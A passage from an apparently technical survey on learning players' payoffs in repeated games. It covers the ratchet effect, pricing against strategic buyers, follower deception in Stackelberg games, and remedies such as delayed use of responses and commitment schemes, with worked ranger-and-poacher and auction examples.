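The number of action combinations soon becomes a serious obstacle. Twenty drivers with two actions each have more than a million combinations, and the first lower bound applies to every method that learns all the payoffs. A principal who knew that only a few quantities mattered, such as the delay on each road, might need far fewer rounds, but the general method doesn't use such knowledge. Zhang and colleagues show that once the principal knows all the payoffs, the number of further rounds needed to steer the players depends on the numbers of players and actions and not on *M*. They leave open whether a principal could steer players without first learning the whole game.

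The principal must also see every player's actions in each round. If players move in sequence, the game may rarely reach many of its decision points. In Yorulmaz and Başar's method, the number of rounds grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the lowest probability of reaching any decision point the principal wants to learn about, even when the players cooperate. If ρ is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the method needs 100 times as many rounds.

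Players must also trust the offers and value money as the principal assumes. Suppose the player with payoffs of 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B believes that the principal will honour only 80 per cent of its promises. The principal must then offer 0.625 more for B than for A to make the two equally attractive, so it will overestimate the gap of 0.5 by a quarter. More data will not correct this error. The estimate will also be wrong if the player dislikes taking money for certain actions, or if extra money matters less to a player who has already received a lot.

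The assumption about signals may be harder to satisfy. A learning program can keep a separate record for each signal, but a driver who has spent weeks being paid to yield may not start learning afresh when a different light comes on. It is still unknown whether a principal can learn the payoffs of several no-regret players without signals. The guarantees also depend on players caring about regret, and a player may accept some regret now to hide its payoffs if it expects the principal to use them against it later.

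## Players who hide their preferences

Factory managers in planned economies often had a reason to hide how much their factories could produce. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, pointed out that planners almost everywhere based future targets partly on current performance, so a good year led to a harder target. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied planners who cannot commit to how they will revise a firm's terms. Firms then produce less to avoid more demanding terms later, which economists call the ratchet effect.

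A buyer can also hide their preferences in a sale with two rounds. Suppose the buyer values an item at 0.8 in each round, and the first price is 0.5. The seller raises the second price to 0.8 if the buyer accepts and lowers it to 0.4 if the buyer refuses. Accepting earns the buyer 0.3 now, while refusing earns 0.4 in the second round, which is worth 0.4β now, where β is the buyer's discount factor. The buyer therefore refuses if β is above 0.75.

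An observer who assumed these choices were honest would conclude that the buyer valued the item at between 0.4 and 0.5. A buyer who really valued it at 0.45 would make the same choices, so no test of consistency could detect the deception.

A planner can get a firm to reveal whether it is productive, but at a cost. Suppose producing *y* units costs a productive firm *y*²/4 and an unproductive one *y*²/2, and each unit is worth 1 to the planner. If the planner pays a bonus of 1 per unit, the productive firm earns the most by producing 2 units, for a profit of 1, and the unproductive firm by producing 1 unit, for a profit of 0.5. The planner also charges the highest fixed fee that won't drive the firm out of business, which is 1 for a firm it knows to be productive and 0.5 for one it believes to be unproductive.

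If the productive firm produces only 1 unit in the first year, its profit falls by 0.25. If this convinces the planner that the firm is unproductive, the firm keeps 0.5 the next year instead of nothing. Hiding therefore raises the firm's total discounted profit if its discount factor is above 0.5. With a first-year bonus of 1.5, hiding would cost 0.56, and even a perfectly patient firm would reveal that it is productive. But the planner would then pay more for each unit than it is worth.

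Freixas and colleagues show that, depending on the bonus, productive firms may always hide, always reveal themselves, or do each some of the time. If a higher bonus makes hiding more costly, the best first-year bonus is at least as high as the best bonus for a single year. In Laffont and Tirole's model in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988), however, no first-period scheme gets every type of agent to reveal itself.

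### Buyers who refuse on purpose

Website owners face this problem when they sell advertising space to the same buyer thousands of times a day. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who names a price in each round, which the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller announces its pricing method in advance, and the buyer chooses the responses that earn it the most in the long run.

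An ordinary no-regret pricing method can do very badly here. If the buyer refuses every price above 0.05, the method ends up charging about 0.05. The seller then has almost no regret, because the buyer refused all higher prices. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

One of their methods starts at a price of 1, lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal, and never raises it. Accepting no longer leads to a higher price, so the buyer's only reason to refuse is to get a lower price in later rounds. For a game of 10,000 rounds, the recommended reduction is about 1 per cent per refusal. A buyer with a value of 0.8 then starts accepting at the prices in the table.

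| Buyer's discount factor | Price at which the buyer starts accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.999 | 0.07 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.008 |

A seller who knew the discount factor could calculate the value of 0.8 from any of these prices. But the seller could not use this knowledge to raise the price, because a buyer who expected the increase would refuse for longer.

The method works well only if the buyer is much less patient than the seller. This can be realistic in advertising, where showing an ad to someone who has just looked at a product is worth much more today than next month. If *T*<sub>γ</sub> is the sum of the buyer's discount factors over the game's *T* rounds, the seller's total loss is at most proportional to *T*<sub>γ</sub>√*T*. In a long game, *T*<sub>γ</sub> is about 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,000 for 0.999.

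Amin and colleagues also give a method for buyers whose value varies randomly from round to round. The seller tests a set of prices, then charges the most profitable one for a while, ignoring the buyer's responses. The buyer can influence later prices only by lying during the tests, so the seller makes the tests long enough for lying to be expensive. A seller facing an honest buyer would need fewer test rounds.

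With any pricing method, the seller loses at least *T*<sub>γ</sub>/12 for some buyer value. If the buyer doesn't discount the future, this is a twelfth of a unit per round, however long the game lasts. The proof uses the fact that a buyer can always act as if it had a different value. The seller's method is therefore equivalent to a menu from which each buyer picks the treatment it likes best, as in a single sale. A seller in a single sale can't charge every buyer nearly its full value, because buyers with high values would claim to have low ones.

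The seller can still learn the values of a perfectly patient buyer. If the seller sets prices at random and never adjusts them, the buyer has no reason to lie, and its responses soon reveal how its values are distributed. The seller loses revenue only because it can't use what it learns without giving the buyer a reason to lie.

### Acting as if one had other payoffs

A follower can mislead a leader in a similar way. The ranger loses 10 from poaching in an unpatrolled north and 3 from poaching in an unpatrolled south. Using binary search, the ranger settled on patrolling the north on 40 per cent of nights, losing 1.2 per night. Suppose the poacher earns 2 in an unpatrolled north, −2 in a patrolled north, 1 in an unpatrolled south and 0 in a patrolled south. The gaps are the same as before, −3 and 2. An honest poacher ends up in the south, earning 0.4 per night.

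The poacher can do better by pretending to be keener on the north. If the poacher goes north during the search whenever the ranger is there on less than 75 per cent of nights, the ranger concludes that only a 75 per cent patrol will keep the poacher away. The ranger adopts that patrol, since it would lose at least 2.5 per night by giving up the north and loses 2.25 by protecting it. The poacher then has the south to itself on three nights out of four and earns 0.75.

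Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, studied this kind of deception for followers who can imitate any type on a known list. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, allowed the follower to act as if it had any payoffs. They proved that the follower can bring about an outcome if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. In the example, the ranger can keep its loss to about 2.31 by patrolling the north on 77 per cent of nights, so the poacher has nearly reached the limit of what deception can achieve.

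In the proof, the follower threatens the leader with the worst possible response to any strategy except the one it wants the leader to choose. Birmpas and colleagues show that whatever a follower could achieve with arbitrary responses, it could also achieve by best responding to some set of false payoffs. The follower can therefore avoid threats that no set of payoffs would produce, which might give it away, and a leader who checks the responses for consistency will find nothing wrong.

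The follower can also compute the best deception in polynomial time. For each of its actions, it solves a linear program to find the best outcome it can bring about with that action. It then picks the best of these outcomes and constructs false payoffs that lead to it. If several strategies look equally good to the leader, the leader might not choose the one the follower wants. In all but exceptional games, the follower can avoid this by giving up an arbitrarily small part of its gain. The follower needs to know the leader's payoffs to do all this.

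Whether a follower gains from deception, and in which direction, depends on *W*, the part of its payoff that depends only on what the leader does. Suppose the poacher has the same gaps but also loses 2 whenever the ranger is in the north, perhaps because its camp is there. It does best by pretending always to prefer the south. The ranger then patrols the south every night and loses nothing, and the poacher earns 0 instead of −0.4. Both poachers would respond identically if they were honest, so the ranger could not learn from honest responses which kind of deception to expect.

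Deception can therefore help or hurt the leader. In one example by Gan and colleagues, a leader who trusts the follower earns almost nothing but could have earned 0.5 by ignoring what the follower seemed to reveal. In their simulations of randomly generated games, however, trusting a deceitful follower usually reduced the leader's payoff very little, because harmful and helpful deceptions tended to offset each other. The loss was greatest when the players' interests partly conflicted, and it grew with the number of types the follower could imitate.

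### Delaying the use of responses

One remedy is to make the follower wait for any benefit from lying. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a leader who uses each response only after a delay of *D* rounds. If the follower's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and its discount factor is γ, a lie can gain it at most

$$\gamma^{D}+\gamma^{D+1}+\cdots=\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}.$$

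The follower will never give up more than this amount in the current round. To keep the amount below 0.01, the leader needs a delay of 66 rounds if γ is 0.9, 917 rounds if γ is 0.99, and about 11,500 rounds if γ is 0.999.

Even with a delay, the follower can lie when doing so barely lowers its payoff. On a scale where the poacher's payoffs run from 0 to 1, going to the wrong area lowers its payoff by less than 0.01 if the ranger patrols the north on between 39.2 and 40.8 per cent of nights. The ranger can't trust the poacher's responses within this range, so it has to use a robust search, which allows for false answers near the boundary, and choose a final patrol safely to one side of that boundary.

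This is harder with many areas to protect, because there are more boundaries. Haghtalab and colleagues found that the ranger can search for a single patrol instead of finding the best one separately for each area the poacher might attack. The number of probes needed is roughly proportional to the number of areas, whereas the best earlier method needed a number proportional to the cube of the number of areas.

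The simplest way to delay the use of responses is to run *D* copies of the search in turn, but this can multiply the leader's loss by *D*. It is often cheaper to plan a whole batch of probes in advance and look at the responses only when the batch is complete. With *n* areas, the total loss over *T* rounds is then roughly proportional to

$$n\left(\log T+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

In some games, including this one, a leader who doesn't know the follower's discount factor can run several searches with increasingly long delays and combine their results, though with a larger loss.

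A delay doesn't work against a follower who is as patient as the leader. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) considers fully strategic followers and finds that in the worst case, the leader cannot learn enough to reach its best outcome. It also finds that in most games, a leader can learn effectively even from a follower who knows the whole game. This fits the simulations by Gan and colleagues, but an average over many games may not hold for a ranger whose interests conflict with the poacher's.

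### Promising how the data will be used

Another remedy is to promise not to use what the player reveals. If the seller in the two-round sale commits to a price of 0.5 in both rounds, the buyer accepts twice and the seller earns 1. Without the promise, the seller earns 0.4 from a patient buyer, who refuses in the first round and pays 0.4 in the second, and 1.3 from an impatient buyer, who pays 0.5 and then 0.8. The promise is therefore worth making if the seller thinks the probability that the buyer is patient is at least one third.

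A leader can also promise to use the information in a way that makes lying unattractive. In another example by Gan and colleagues, a poacher's preferences depend on black-market prices, which the ranger doesn't know. The poacher loses 1 if they meet. The ranger gains 1 for catching the poacher in the north and 0.99 in the south, and loses 1 if the poacher escapes.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
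| **Poacher's payoff in an unpatrolled north** | 3 | 1 |
| **Poacher's payoff in an unpatrolled south** | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Ranger's best share of patrols in the north** | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| **Ranger's payoff from that patrol** | 1/2 | 0 |

Each type is indifferent between the areas under the patrol meant for that type, so the ranger can get the poacher to go north by patrolling there very slightly less. An honest type A poacher earns 0. If the poacher imitates type B, the ranger patrols the north only half the time, and the poacher earns 1 by going there. The ranger then earns 0 instead of 1/2.

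To prevent this, the ranger can announce that it will patrol the north slightly more than half the time against any poacher that behaves like type B. A true type B poacher then goes south, so a type A poacher pretending to be type B must also go south, where it loses 1/3 on average. Type A therefore does better by being honest. If the types are equally common, the ranger earns 0.2475 on average, compared with 0.25 if poachers were always honest and 0 if it ignored the deception.

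This solution depends on the poacher keeping up the pretence. If the poacher could act on its true preferences once the ranger had settled on a patrol, it would go north and earn about 1. Gan and colleagues leave this case for future work.

With many types, the leader's problem is much harder than the follower's. Gan and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a set of promises that comes close to the best one. Linear programming can find the best set efficiently if the leader can choose at random among several strategies for each type and considers only promises that make honesty best for every type. Randomising can also make the promises more effective. In one example, it raises the ranger's average payoff from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

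### What the no-regret assumption rules out

A principal who learns payoffs by paying players takes none of these precautions. The principal's method recovers the payoffs of every player whose regret stays within the assumed limit, so a player who misleads the principal throughout must have regret proportional to the number of rounds.

For example, suppose the player with payoffs of 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B wants the principal to believe that A is better by 0.9, rather than the true 0.5. The player behaves as someone with a gap of 0.9 would, so the principal's offers settle at around 0.55 for A and 1.45 for B. Including these offers, A is worth 1.25 to the player and B is worth 1.65. To keep the offers there, the player has to take each action half the time, which earns it an average of 1.45 per round. Always taking B at the same offers would have earned 1.65, so its regret is 0.2 per round.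 After 10,000 rounds its regret is 2,000, far above the limit of 100 that the principal assumed.

But the deception hasn't reduced the player's earnings, since an honest player also earns about 1.45 per round while the principal is learning. The regret of 0.2 comes from comparing the player's earnings with what it would have earned by always taking B if the offers had stayed the same, but the offers would have changed if it had always taken B.

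The player can profit from the deception later. If the principal wants the player to take B from then on, and values B highly enough, it will pay about 0.9 per round instead of 0.5, so the player gains about 0.4 in every remaining round. The no-regret assumption excludes this deception even though it can be profitable, and a player who cares about its total earnings has a good reason to violate the assumption.

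It also matters when regret is assumed to be low. If the game continues for another 990,000 rounds and the player has no further regret, its total of 2,000 averages only 0.002 per round, so by the end it looks like an ordinary no-regret player. The principal's guarantee rules out this deception only because it assumes that regret is already low while the principal is learning. The learner in the impossibility result of Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar is likewise allowed some regret, which it can use to hide its payoffs.

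Some players may want low regret but also need protection from an opponent who exploits how they learn. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for bidding rules that keep regret low and also limit the revenue an auctioneer can extract. A bidder using such a rule would lose less to an auctioneer who adapts to its bids, so it would have less reason to hide its value.

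The assumption is most plausible for a program that runs a standard learning rule and doesn't plan ahead, but the program's owner may plan ahead. An advertiser who values a click at 0.8 can tell its bidding program that a click is worth 0.5. The program may then have almost no regret when regret is calculated with 0.5, and an observer who studies its bids will accurately recover 0.5 instead of the advertiser's true value.
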